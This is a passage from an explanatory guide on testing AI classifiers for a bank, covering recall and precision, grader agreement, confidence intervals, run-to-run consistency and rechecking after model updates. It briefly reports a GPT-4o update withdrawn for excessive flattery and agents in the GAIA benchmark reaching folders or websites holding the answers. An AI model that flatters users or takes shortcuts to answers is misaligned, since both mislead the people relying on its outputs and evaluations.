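Two other measures separate the kinds of error. Recall is the share of messages showing difficulty that the system flags, which is 85 out of 100 for A. Precision is the share of flagged messages that show difficulty. A flags 120 messages and is right about 85 of them, so its precision is 71%. Recall matters most to customers who need help, and precision matters most to the staff who read the flagged messages. The International Network gives the example of an employer sorting job applications, who might want high recall to avoid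 losing strong candidates, or high precision to avoid interviewing weak ones.

A system can usually score higher on one of these measures by scoring lower on the other. If it flagged every message, its recall would be 100% but its precision would be only 10%. The bank therefore needs to see both figures.

Precision also depends on how common financial difficulty is. The bank probably had to search for its 100 examples, and in everyday use perhaps only 2% of messages show difficulty, or 200 out of 10,000. If each system makes mistakes at the same rates as in the test, recall stays the same but precision falls. A finds 170 of these messages and raises about 381 false alarms, so its precision falls from 71% to 31%. B finds 110 and raises about 54 false alarms, so its precision falls to 67%.

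Accuracy is even less useful in this setting. System A would be 95.9% accurate and system B 98.6%. A system that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate, so a bank that chose by accuracy would prefer it to A.

If the first bank chooses A over B, it will find 60 more struggling customers in every 10,000 messages and raise about 327 more false alarms. Staff will therefore read about 387 extra messages, or between six and seven for each extra customer they find. That seems well worth it if reading a message takes a few minutes, but the bank that sends automatic letters might prefer B.

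### Check the automatic grader

A simple program can score these flags, because each one is either right or wrong. If the assistant also writes a sentence for staff explaining why it flagged each message, a person would need a long time to judge whether thousands of these explanations are fair, so testers often use another language model as the grader.

AI graders affect results more than buyers might expect. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks were more likely to rank models similarly if both used an AI grader. Once they controlled for this, a shared subject no longer made similar rankings more likely. When they also separated the other two formats, multiple choice and written answers marked by exact matching, a shared subject did have an effect, but a smaller one than a shared format. Results from those two formats were harder to tell apart, which suggests that the differences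 come more from the grader than from the written answers.

The International Network recommends comparing an automatic grader with human judgements on a representative sample. The overall level of agreement can mislead in the same way as accuracy. Suppose people read 100 of the assistant's explanations and find 80 good and 20 bad, while the grader approves all 80 good ones and 12 of the bad ones. The grader agrees with people 88% of the time, but it misses more than half of the bad explanations and would put the share of good ones at 92% instead of 80%.

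The Network also warns that testers may come to measure whatever a machine can grade easily. A bank might measure the length and politeness of the explanations because those are simple to score, when staff mainly need to know whether the explanations are true.

### Set the pass mark before testing

The bank should write down its pass mark before anyone sees a result, as the researchers did in the eye-screening trial. Otherwise a team that has worked on system B for six months may convince itself that 55% recall is promising. The International Network calls agreeing on the method and objectives in advance "preregistration", and regards it as best practice. But its guide doesn't cover interpreting results, so it doesn't explain how to choose the pass mark.

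The bank can narrow the range by considering how well its current method works and how many messages its staff can read. If the keyword search finds 60 of the 100 struggling customers, a system that finds fewer would leave customers worse off, which rules out B. If the bank receives 10,000 messages a day and its team can read 600 of them, a system must not flag more than 600. A would flag about 551, which leaves little room for a busy day.

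The bank might then require recall of at least 80%, no more than 600 flags for every 10,000 messages, and recall of at least 60% for customers who only hint at their difficulties. The third condition stops a system from passing the test by catching only the easy messages. The limit of 600 comes from the size of the team, but the 80% is a judgement about how many struggling customers the bank is prepared to miss. Statistical methods can't settle that judgement, so the board should make it, since it already has to set the bank's appetite for model risk. The bank must also allow for chance, because a system that catches 85 out of 100 struggling customers in one test may still have a true recall of 80% or less.

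### Test the whole system

A pass still applies only to what the bank tested. Suppose system A's model finds 85 of the 100 struggling customers, but the support team has a backlog and gets to only four out of five flagged messages in time. The bank then helps 68 of them, even if the model has a perfect score on a public benchmark. The model also can't flag a message that never reaches it, such as a photograph of a handwritten letter that the bank's software fails to read.

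Even the model may differ from the one in the published tests. The International Network notes that different companies can supply the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save money or limits how much text it can take in. The bank should therefore run its test through the same supplier, settings and software that it will use with customers. It should also follow some messages through to the phone call or letter.

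*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes how well tests before launch predict performance afterwards as an open research question. The best way for a bank to find out is to run a trial in which staff also read a random sample of the messages the assistant did not flag.

### What a supplier's report must disclose

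Suppliers rarely publish enough detail for a buyer to check their scores. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They looked for a few basic settings needed to rerun a test, such as the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. After grouping duplicates, they found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of these settings. Some settings may be missing because websites copied scores without them. But where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, developers' reports contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' reports contained 17% of them on average.

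Buyers can seldom check a score against a second source. For 98% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model in 181 cases, and in just over half of these their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the threshold does not account for.

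A good checklist for suppliers' reports comes from an unlikely field. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote theirs for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Most of it applies equally well to a bank's supplier. Before relying on a score, the bank should ask for:

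- the exact version of the model, the settings, and any safety filters that were switched on
- the number and type of test items, with at least one example and its answer
- the scoring method and, for an automatic grader, which model did the grading and how often it agreed with people
- the number of runs and the margin of error
- the score of a person or an existing method on the same test
- any changes to a public benchmark, since OpenAI, for example, once turned a multiple-choice test into one with open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic

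For a task like flagging messages, the bank also needs the number of each kind of error, because "95% accurate" could describe either system A or system B. It needs to ask the supplier where the test items came from and whether the model could have seen them in training.

McCaslin and colleagues note that their checklist covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A supplier could fully answer every question about a test that has nothing to do with bank customers. The answers would help the bank decide which models to try on its own 1,000 messages, but could not replace that test. If a supplier refuses to answer, the bank cannot soundly compare that supplier's score with others.

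## Testing whether a system gives consistent results

A pass on the bank's test comes from one day, one set of messages and one way of running the assistant. Before relying on it, the bank needs to know how far the result would have moved if something unimportant had been different. Three sources of variation matter:

- **Repeated runs.** The same system reads the same message again and gives another answer.
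- **Harmless rewording.** A customer makes the same point in other words, or the bank phrases its instructions differently, and the answer changes.
- **Test set-up.** Another tester uses different software, settings or limits and gets a different score for the same model.

Running the test twice shows only the variation between runs. To find other sources of variation, the bank has to reword the messages and have someone else run the test.

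### Why a model can answer the same question differently

A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the software then picks one. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) describes this sampling as the basis of generative AI and notes that by default it comes with no guarantee of correctness. Suppose the assistant gives "difficulty" a probability of 70% for some message and "no difficulty" 30%. If the software draws at random in those proportions, it will flag the message in about seven runs out of ten. With the temperature (the randomness setting) at zero, the software always picks the most likely option, which should make every run identical.

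Setting a model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, often doesn't produce identical answers in practice. Computers round numbers, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can change with the number of other requests a server is handling and with how its chips schedule the work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the causes of inconsistent results. If two words are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change the choice, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from the changed word. Many reasoning models also don't let the user set the temperature.

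Variation between runs can have little effect on the overall score. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, reports six runs of a system built on GPT-4o mini over 1,540 questions at temperature zero. The highest and lowest scores were 0.84 percentage points apart, or 13 questions. But more than 13 answers may have changed, because a newly right answer cancels out a newly wrong one in the score.

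### How precise one score is

In the bank's test, system A found 85 of the 100 customers in difficulty. Another 100 customers might have given 81 or 90. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty: if the bank repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh customers, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true recall. For a proportion p measured on n cases, the usual approximation is

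p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.85 and n = 100, the margin is about 7 percentage points, so the interval runs from roughly 78% to 92%. System A scored above the 80% pass mark the bank had set, but its true recall could still be slightly below it. With about 200 cases and the same score, the lower end of the interval would rise to about 80%.

A margin of error of 3 percentage points requires about 545 cases. If 2% of everyday messages show a customer in difficulty, somebody would have to read around 27,000 messages to find that many. Searching for likely messages is quicker, but it tends to find customers who use obvious words.

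The margins are much wider for smaller groups. Suppose 40 of the 100 customers only hint at their problems, and the assistant finds 26 of them. Its score of 65% is above the bank's separate pass mark of 60% for this group, but the interval runs from about 50% to 80%. The formula also treats the cases as independent, but ten messages from one customer give the bank less information than ten messages from ten customers.

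### Reruns cannot replace new messages

It is tempting to run the same 100 messages ten times and treat the result as 1,000 measurements. The following formula shows why that fails. For n messages run K times each,

variance of the mean score = B / n + W / (nK)

B is the between-item variance, which measures how much messages differ in how often the assistant gets them right. W is the within-item variance, which measures how much the answer to a single message changes from run to run. Running each message more times (a larger K) shrinks only the term that contains W, while using more messages (a larger n) shrinks both terms.

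Suppose the assistant always flags 80 of the 100 messages, never flags 10, and flags the remaining 10 half the time. Its average recall is 85%, B is 0.1025 and W is 0.025. The bank can spend its effort in different ways:

| Messages showing difficulty | Runs of each | Total runs | 95% margin for future customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ±7.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ±6.4 points |
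| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.2 points |

However often the bank reran the 100 messages, the margin would never fall below 6.3 points.

The bank can still find W only by rerunning the messages, and two runs are enough for a first estimate. It halves the share of messages whose answer changed between runs. In this example, about 5 in 100 would change, giving an estimate of 0.025 for W.

Real tests show the same pattern, though W is not always so small. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within what they are authorised to do, ran five models five times each. A single run's score differed from the five-run average by 3 points on average, and the choice of scenarios added more uncertainty than that. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had AI agents decide whether data showed that investment returns were predictable. For three leading models,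 differences between runs on the same data accounted for 26–46% of the variance in a single decision. On data with no predictability to find, all three runs agreed in 70–85% of cases for those models, and in 45% for a weaker one, Qwen3-32B.

NIST published guidance on these statistics, NIST AI 800-3, in February 2026. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that its central distinction is between two quantities that people report under the same name. Benchmark accuracy is performance on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance on the wider population of similar questions, and it needs a different calculation.

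If the claim is only about those 100 messages, B drops out of the formula because the claim doesn't extend to other messages. After ten runs, the margin would be about 1 point. A supplier could therefore truthfully report "85%, plus or minus 1" even though the margin for next month's customers was more than six times as wide. The bank should ask whether a margin of error covers only the tested messages or also future ones.

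NIST also recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that can separate how well an AI model performs from how hard each question is. In NIST's guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use the method to split up the variance and estimate each item's difficulty. They tried it on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, according to *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, a summary for general readers. The method can give more precise estimates of uncertainty, but only if the analyst specifies the regression correctly. A bank comparing two systems on 100 cases has less to gain, and the simple formula will probably be enough.

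### What an average hides

Two assistants can both be 95% accurate in every run but differ in how consistently they answer each message. If the first makes its errors at random, each message has a 5% chance of a wrong answer in each run. The chance of ten right answers in a row is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%, so over ten runs this assistant gives at least one wrong answer on about 40% of messages. If the second always fails on the same 5% of messages, it answers the other 95% correctly in all ten runs.

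To see this difference, researchers report both the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in several runs and the share that it solves every time. The table shows some results. The first two rows come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) and the others from *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), which tested Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest reasoning effort and Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort.

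| Model and test | Runs | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, business workflows | 20 | 91.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.4, short coding tasks | 5 | 97.0% | 88.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, *Humanity's First Exam* | 4 | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, *Humanity's First Exam* | 4 | 81.2% | 53.9% |

The gap widens with the number of runs, so the 20-run row is not directly comparable with the others. But GPT-5.4's business result is still poor for anyone hoping to automate that work.

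Fable 5.2 averaged 93.4% in a single run and solved 91.5% of the questions in all four runs. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved only about 76% in all four, so most of its errors fell on the same questions each time. Haiku 5.5 averaged 68.7% in a single run and solved 53.9% of the questions in all four. That is between the roughly 22% expected if its errors were independent and the 69% expected if they fell on the same questions every time.

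Consistency can also change which model a buyer should choose. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved 36. But Astra solved 15 tasks all five times, compared with 9 for Opus. A buyer who can check several attempts and keep the best would prefer Opus, while one who gets a single attempt would have reason to prefer Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score from run to run but the least steady results on individual tasks, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

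### Fifteen models, run five times each

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have done the fullest study of the problem. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The team used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

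Each agent tried each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team also gave the agents five rewordings of each task, made their tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data they received. The team then calculated twelve measures from the results, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety.

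The measure closest to the bank's problem is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, which looks harsh for a single failure. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that an earlier version gave every task with mixed results a score of zero because of a statistical error, which the team corrected after four readers pointed it out.

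In the corrected figures, average outcome consistency across the two benchmarks ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an outcome consistency of 0.795 and an accuracy of 60.3% for that model in customer service. The consistency formula implies that GPT-5.2 succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between a fifth and a third of the tasks, so a customer who asked that agent for a refund twice could get different decisions.

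An agent can score highly for consistency and still perform poorly. The least accurate of the 15 agents completed 17% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, because it consistently failed. GPT-5.5 completed 71% and scored a lower 0.71. Any pass mark for consistency therefore has to be accompanied by one for quality.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in overall reliability, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models' runs vary more because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. One objection is that greater accuracy will eventually solve the problem, since a model that is always right is also always consistent. They accept this for a perfect model, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that two models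 with equal accuracy can still fail in different ways.

Work on other models gives the objection some support. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, on finding the causes of faults in computer systems, running each case three times. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol, but the share solved in some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%, so nearly all the benefit was in reliability. Fable 5.2's figures also suggest that the newest models can be very steady on some tests, but they are less steady on harder work. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), which has agents program inside a game engine, the success rate was about 31 points lower when a task had to be solved in all five runs than when one success in five was enough. Consistency seems to depend heavily on how hard the task is for the model, which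 is one more reason for a bank to measure it on its own messages.

### Rewording the messages and the instructions

Rabanser and colleagues measured the effect of rewording by dividing an agent's accuracy on reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals. Across the 15 agents, the ratio ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. Most agents handled broken tools better than rephrased requests. Rewording reduced accuracy more on GAIA's open-ended tasks than on customer service tasks, where the agent has fewer ways to go wrong. Flagging a message is a narrower task than either, so rewording may affect the bank's assistant less.

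Like an average, the ratio can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording breaks ten answers and repairs ten others, the ratio stays at 1 although 20 answers have changed. It is also easy for an inaccurate system to score well. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* records a perfect 1.0 for an agent that was right 20.5% of the time. A better test for the bank is to pair each message with its reworded version and measure the share of pairs that get different answers. Some answers would change without any rewording, so the bank should subtract the share that change when it reruns the original messages.

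The rewordings must keep the meaning. "I can't pay my rent this month" and "Rent is going to be impossible this month" should get the same answer. "Rent might be tight this month" is milder, so an assistant may be right to answer it differently. Before the test, two members of staff should agree that each pair is equivalent. The Princeton team used GPT-4o to write its versions, which saves time, but a bank should also include the spelling mistakes, slang and second-language English that its customers write.

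The bank can't control how customers write, but it can choose one set of instructions for the assistant and keep it fixed. Testing reworded versions of those instructions is still worthwhile. If recall varies between 75% and 88% when someone rephrases a sentence, the bank probably got its 85% partly by luck, and a later edit to the instructions could reduce it.

### The same model in different hands

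Changing a test's set-up can affect results more than rerunning or rewording the test. *HAL*, Princeton University's public ranking of AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on the CORE-Bench test once the team replaced the software that connects the model to its tools. Correcting some grading errors by hand raised the score further, and the team declared the test solved. AISI has found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability.

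Some differences in scores come from mistakes in the test set-up. When Princeton University audited its own set-up for GAIA, it found that the agents could open a folder containing the correct answers, and that some had gone straight to websites that published them. Both faults could raise scores. Missing software also lowered scores by making the agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. A bank that saw only the accuracy score could not have detected any of these faults.

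The best check is to give the written test plan to a second team and see whether they get the same score. If both teams use the same 100 messages, differences between messages cannot explain a gap in their scores. In the example with W = 0.025, run-to-run variation would rarely put the two teams more than about 4 points apart. If one team gets 85% and the other 76%, they should look for a difference in the settings, the model version or the scoring before drawing conclusions about the model.

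### When to stop testing

There is no standard number of times to rerun a test. In *Business Arena* (2026), where AI agents run businesses in a simulated market, consistent differences between models accounted for 89% of the variation in scores averaged over five runs and 94% over ten, so the second five runs added little. All the runs used the same simulated market, and they cannot show how the ranking would change in a different market.

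Three runs can be too few to show how consistent a system is. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested whether models reject engineering problems that have no solution. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 such problems in three runs, but only 12 in a later run. The researchers could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its answers varied more than the three earlier runs had shown.

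AISI has released optstop, a free tool that checks during a test whether more runs are needed. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works. After each batch of results, the tool calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true score with a stated probability (97% by default), given the data and the statistical model. It stops once the interval is narrower than a width the tester has chosen. A width of 5 points, for example, means a margin of about 2.5 either way. The tool applies this rule to each item and to each combination of model and task, so it can stop rerunning a single message once the answers are steady. A second rule lets it stop before reaching the target width if the interval has almost stopped shrinking.

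Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, with about 200 items and ten runs of each. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and its scores differed from the full test's by 0.6 points on average. It saved most when scores were continuous, such as averaged marks for a piece of writing, and least, on average, when answers were either right or wrong, as the bank's flags are. The tool can save less on a test with fewer items or reruns.

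The tool assumes that items arrive in random order, but the AISI testing software it works with does not shuffle them unless the tester turns that on. The intervals can also be too narrow. In a simulation of right-or-wrong scores, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. Finally, the tool cannot create new messages. With 100 cases, the interval for future customers would never get as narrow as 5 points, so the tool would probably stop under its second rule. That would mean only that further runs no longer helped, and the bank would still need more cases.

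The design of optstop also reflects AISI's priorities. It is much slower to stop when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single success at something dangerous may matter a great deal. A bank usually worries about rare failures in a system that nearly always works, and optstop has no such safeguard for those. The bank could get the same protection by reversing the scoring, so that each missed customer counts as a "success".

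A team that reruns its test until the score first rises above 80% will pass some systems by luck. A stopping rule based on precision avoids this common abuse, because the team stops once it knows the score precisely enough, whatever the score is.

### How much consistency a regulated use needs

The rules for banks give no figure. Rabanser and colleagues don't give one either, but they propose that organisations set minimum levels before moving an agent from a trial into everyday use, with higher levels where people check less of its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reads its output but unacceptable when it works on its own. By that reasoning, the bank that sends automatic letters needs a more consistent assistant than the bank whose staff read every flagged message. But those staff can catch only false alarms. Nobody at either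 bank reviews the messages that the assistant fails to flag, so neither bank has a human check for the customers it misses.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to deal with than random ones, because the organisation can find them and work around them. That is true for the bank, but consistent failures can be worse for a customer. Suppose an assistant has a recall of 85% and a customer writes three times about the same problem. If misses are random, the chance of missing all three messages is about 0.3%. If the assistant always misses this kind of message, the customer never gets help. If these customers share a dialect or a disability, the bank may also have a discrimination problem. Consistent failures are therefore better only if the bank looks for them and acts on what it finds.

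Random errors also raise a problem of fairness, since two customers in the same position get different treatment for no reason the bank could explain. One remedy is to run each message through the assistant several times. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of AI analysis of customer feedback, describes earlier work that takes the most common answer, or treats disagreement between runs as a sign of low confidence. Disagreement is more useful to the bank, because taking the most common answer does not help with a message that the assistant flags half the time. Sending staff every message flagged at least once in three runs would raise recall in the earlier example from 85% to about 89%. It would also produce more false alarms, and system A already produces about 551 flags a day for a team that can read 600.

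Identical answers are the wrong goal for some work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it offered the same ideas every time. They also warn that some agents may be most accurate at a temperature above zero, in which case insisting on identical output would lead to more errors. If the bank's assistant drafts letters, the wording can vary, but two customers in the same position need the same offer of help, the same deadline and the same facts about their accounts, so the bank should compare those details between runs.

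A bank can get perfect repeatability by storing the assistant's first answer to each message and returning it whenever the same text arrives again. That would help the bank show what the assistant decided when a customer complains, but another customer who described the same problem in slightly different words might still get a different answer.

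## Rechecking a system after the model changes

The bank's test result applies to one model, one set of instructions and the messages customers were sending at the time. If system A passes and goes into use, the supplier may later replace the model, staff may edit the instructions, and customers may start writing about things the test never included, such as a jump in energy bills. The assistant may still be good enough after any of these changes, but the old result no longer shows that it is.

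How carefully people check the output can also change. The AI Airlock, in which the UK's medical devices regulator (the MHRA) tries out its rules on real products, looked at software that drafts notes of medical consultations. The software's precision in real use was 98.9%. Participants warned that users may check a reliable tool less carefully over time, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The programme considered review time and the amount of editing as indirect signs of this. A bank could likewise record how long staff spend on each flagged message.

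### How much behaviour changes between versions

In the best-known study of the problem, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. They at first reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model that had only switched its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime" would seem to have become much less accurate. In a revised test that included non-prime numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

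Chen and colleagues also found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version had started putting formatting marks around its code. Those models are long out of date, but the bank could have a similar problem. If its software looks for the single word "difficulty" and an updated model starts writing whole sentences, the software may miss cases that the model flagged correctly.

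Developers' own tests can also miss a change. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good, and that it had no specific test for flattery.

A model's answers can get worse even when the model stays the same. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's serving software degraded some of Claude's answers. In the worst hour, one fault sent 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the problems users were reporting. A customer may be unable to tell why answers got worse, just as researchers could not find out why Claude Opus 5's score on impossible engineering problems dropped.

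A change in a system's inputs can affect its performance much as a change of model can. Octopath, another product in the AI Airlock, looks for signs of cancer in images of tissue. It had a recall of about 91%, but its performance varied noticeably from week to week, which the MHRA report attributes to changes in the patient population.

### What suppliers promise

OpenAI sells some models under both dated and undated names. A dated name, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, refers to a fixed version, or snapshot. OpenAI can switch an undated name, such as gpt-5-mini, to a newer snapshot. A bank that uses the undated name may therefore get a different model without changing anything itself, so it should use the dated name where it can.

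Fixed model versions do not last long by a bank's standards. OpenAI is due to shut down several dated GPT-5 models on 10 December 2026, according to a notice quoted by a customer in *Clarification needed*, a post on the company's forum. Three of them are dated 7 August 2025, so they will have lasted 16 months. A bank that spent six months validating one could use it for ten months at most. The customer asked whether the undated name would remain available, which suggests that the naming confuses even firms that already rely on these models.

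Notice periods vary by supplier, type of model and platform:

| Supplier | Notice before withdrawal | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Cloud platforms may use other dates |
| OpenAI, chat and coding variants | At least 3 months | Safety or compliance concerns can shorten it |
| OpenAI, preview models | As little as 2 weeks | OpenAI advises against using them for critical work unless the customer can move quickly |

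The first row comes from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which also advises customers to test replacements on their own tasks well before the retirement date. The other two come from *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026*, a guide for developers. OpenAI sometimes gives longer notice. For one image model, it lists a notice date of 2 June 2026 and a shutdown date of 1 December.

After a Claude model retires, requests to it fail. By contrast, Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its cloud platform, scheduled standard deployments of GPT-4o for retirement on 31 March 2026, with automatic upgrades from 9 March, according to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracker of suppliers' notices. An automatic upgrade is more dangerous for the bank. Somebody will notice within minutes if the model stops working, but if another model replaces it, the flags keep arriving and nobody has a reason to look for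 a change.

### Compare the versions message by message

The bank needs to run the old and new versions on the same labelled messages while it can still use both. It should keep the instructions, settings and software the same, so that only the model differs. Suppose it does this with its 1,000 test messages and both versions are 95% accurate:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
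| **Old version right** | 920 | 30 |
| **Old version wrong** | 30 | 20 |

The update made 30 right answers wrong and corrected 30 others. Average accuracy is unchanged, but 60 customers in 1,000 would now be treated differently. The assistant either flags a customer or doesn't, so each of the 60 gained or lost a flag.

Some of those answers might have changed anyway, as in the rewording test. If the old version answers 20 of the messages differently on a rerun, perhaps 20 of the 60 changes were not caused by the update.

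Comparing the versions on the same messages also gives a more precise result. If b answers get worse and c get better among n messages, the 95% margin for the change in accuracy is about

1.96 × √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

With b and c both 30 and n at 1,000, the margin is 1.5 percentage points. It would be 1.9 points if the bank had tested each version on a separate set of 1,000 messages. The advantage of using the same messages for both versions grows as the number of changed answers falls.

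The bank should then count the changes separately for struggling customers and for everyone else. Suppose that in 20 of the 30 new errors the assistant misses a struggling customer it used to flag, and the other 10 are false alarms. Of the 30 corrected errors, 5 were missed struggling customers and 25 were false alarms.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling customers found | 85 | 70 |
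| Struggling customers missed | 15 | 30 |
| False alarms | 35 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Recall | 85% | 70% |
| Precision | 71% | 78% |

The assistant now fails the bank's 80% pass mark for recall, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If the update had made no real difference, each changed answer among the struggling customers would have been as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A split as uneven as 20 to 5 would then occur only about 0.4% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. Applied to all 1,000 messages, it would show no difference, because 30 answers changed in each direction.

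Staff should also read all 60 changed messages, which might take an afternoon. They may find that a few of the original labels were wrong, or that the customers who lost their flags have something in common, such as writing in a second language.

The bank should store the old version's answers, because it can't generate them again once the supplier withdraws the model. The bank should also use the old test set only for comparing versions and label a fresh batch every few months, so that staff don't gradually fit the instructions to the test set.

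### How often to check

The PRA thinks banks' current monitoring of AI and machine-learning models "is not frequent enough". It gave this view in slides from two meetings with chief risk officers on 20 and 22 October 2025, published the following month as the Bank of England's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025). Most firms tied the frequency of monitoring to a model's risk rating but set no numerical expectations or limits in their policies.

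Retail Banker International, citing the *Financial Times*, repeated the phrase "not frequent enough" in its coverage of the proposal for common tests. According to the slides, the PRA was particularly worried about models that recalibrate themselves, and said a six-month interval may be too long for them. It did not say what interval would be short enough.

The bank's assistant does not recalibrate itself, but an automatic upgrade could change it just as much. If the assistant handles 10,000 messages a day, 200 of them from customers in difficulty, the update above would raise the number of those 200 it misses from 30 to 60. If the update arrived just after a six-monthly check, the assistant would miss about 5,400 more of these messages before the next check.

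Staff would probably not complain, because they would see about 358 flags a day instead of 551, and a larger share would be correct. But the drop is a useful warning. If messages were independent, chance alone would rarely move the daily count by more than about 45. Real counts vary more than that, for example at the end of the month, but a lasting fall of a third would stand out.

Reading a sample of unflagged messages is a much weaker check. About 3 in every 1,000 unflagged messages came from a customer in difficulty before the update, and about 6 did afterwards. A team that read 1,000 of them could easily find 5 in either case. Running the fixed test set every week takes little work and would reveal the drop in recall much sooner. But it can't detect a change in what customers write, so the bank still needs the fresh batches.

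### Triggers and a way back

The Bank of England slides suggest clear, measurable triggers for validating a model again, linked to the risk the board has agreed to accept. For this assistant, the bank might repeat the full validation when:

- the supplier or cloud platform changes the model
- recall on the fixed set falls below 80%, or below 60% for customers who only hint at their difficulties
- more than 30 answers in 1,000 change, beyond the usual variation between runs
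- the number of flags stays more than 20% away from its normal level for a week.

Small edits need their own rule because their effects can add up. Suppose staff edit the instructions five times, and each edit lowers recall by one percentage point, taking it from 85% to 80%. If the bank compares each version only with the previous one, every edit looks harmless. The PRA recommends tracking minor changes as they accumulate. The simplest way is to compare every new version with the one that passed the full validation.

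Poor testing only partly explains declining performance, though the slides describe the decline as "a consequence of poor model development testing". Better testing would help a bank whose test messages were too tidy, but no test before launch could have covered a model that the supplier had not yet released.

A model can also get worse too quickly for the bank to repair it. The PRA suggests approving a fallback model in advance and, in extreme cases, having a kill switch. The bank can restore old instructions at any time if it has saved them, but it can restore the old model only until the supplier withdraws it. Switching the assistant off could do more harm than good, because the keyword search it replaced found 60 of the 100 struggling customers, while the assistant still finds 70 after the bad update. A second model that has already passed the bank's test would be a better fallback.

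The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that some firms expected changing supplier to get harder as AI agents spread through their main business processes.

### Agreeing changes in advance

Medical regulators have gone further than financial ones in deciding how a product may change after approval. In the US, the maker of an AI device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker does not need a new submission for each change described in it. The guidance contains no evidence on how well devices perform after such updates.

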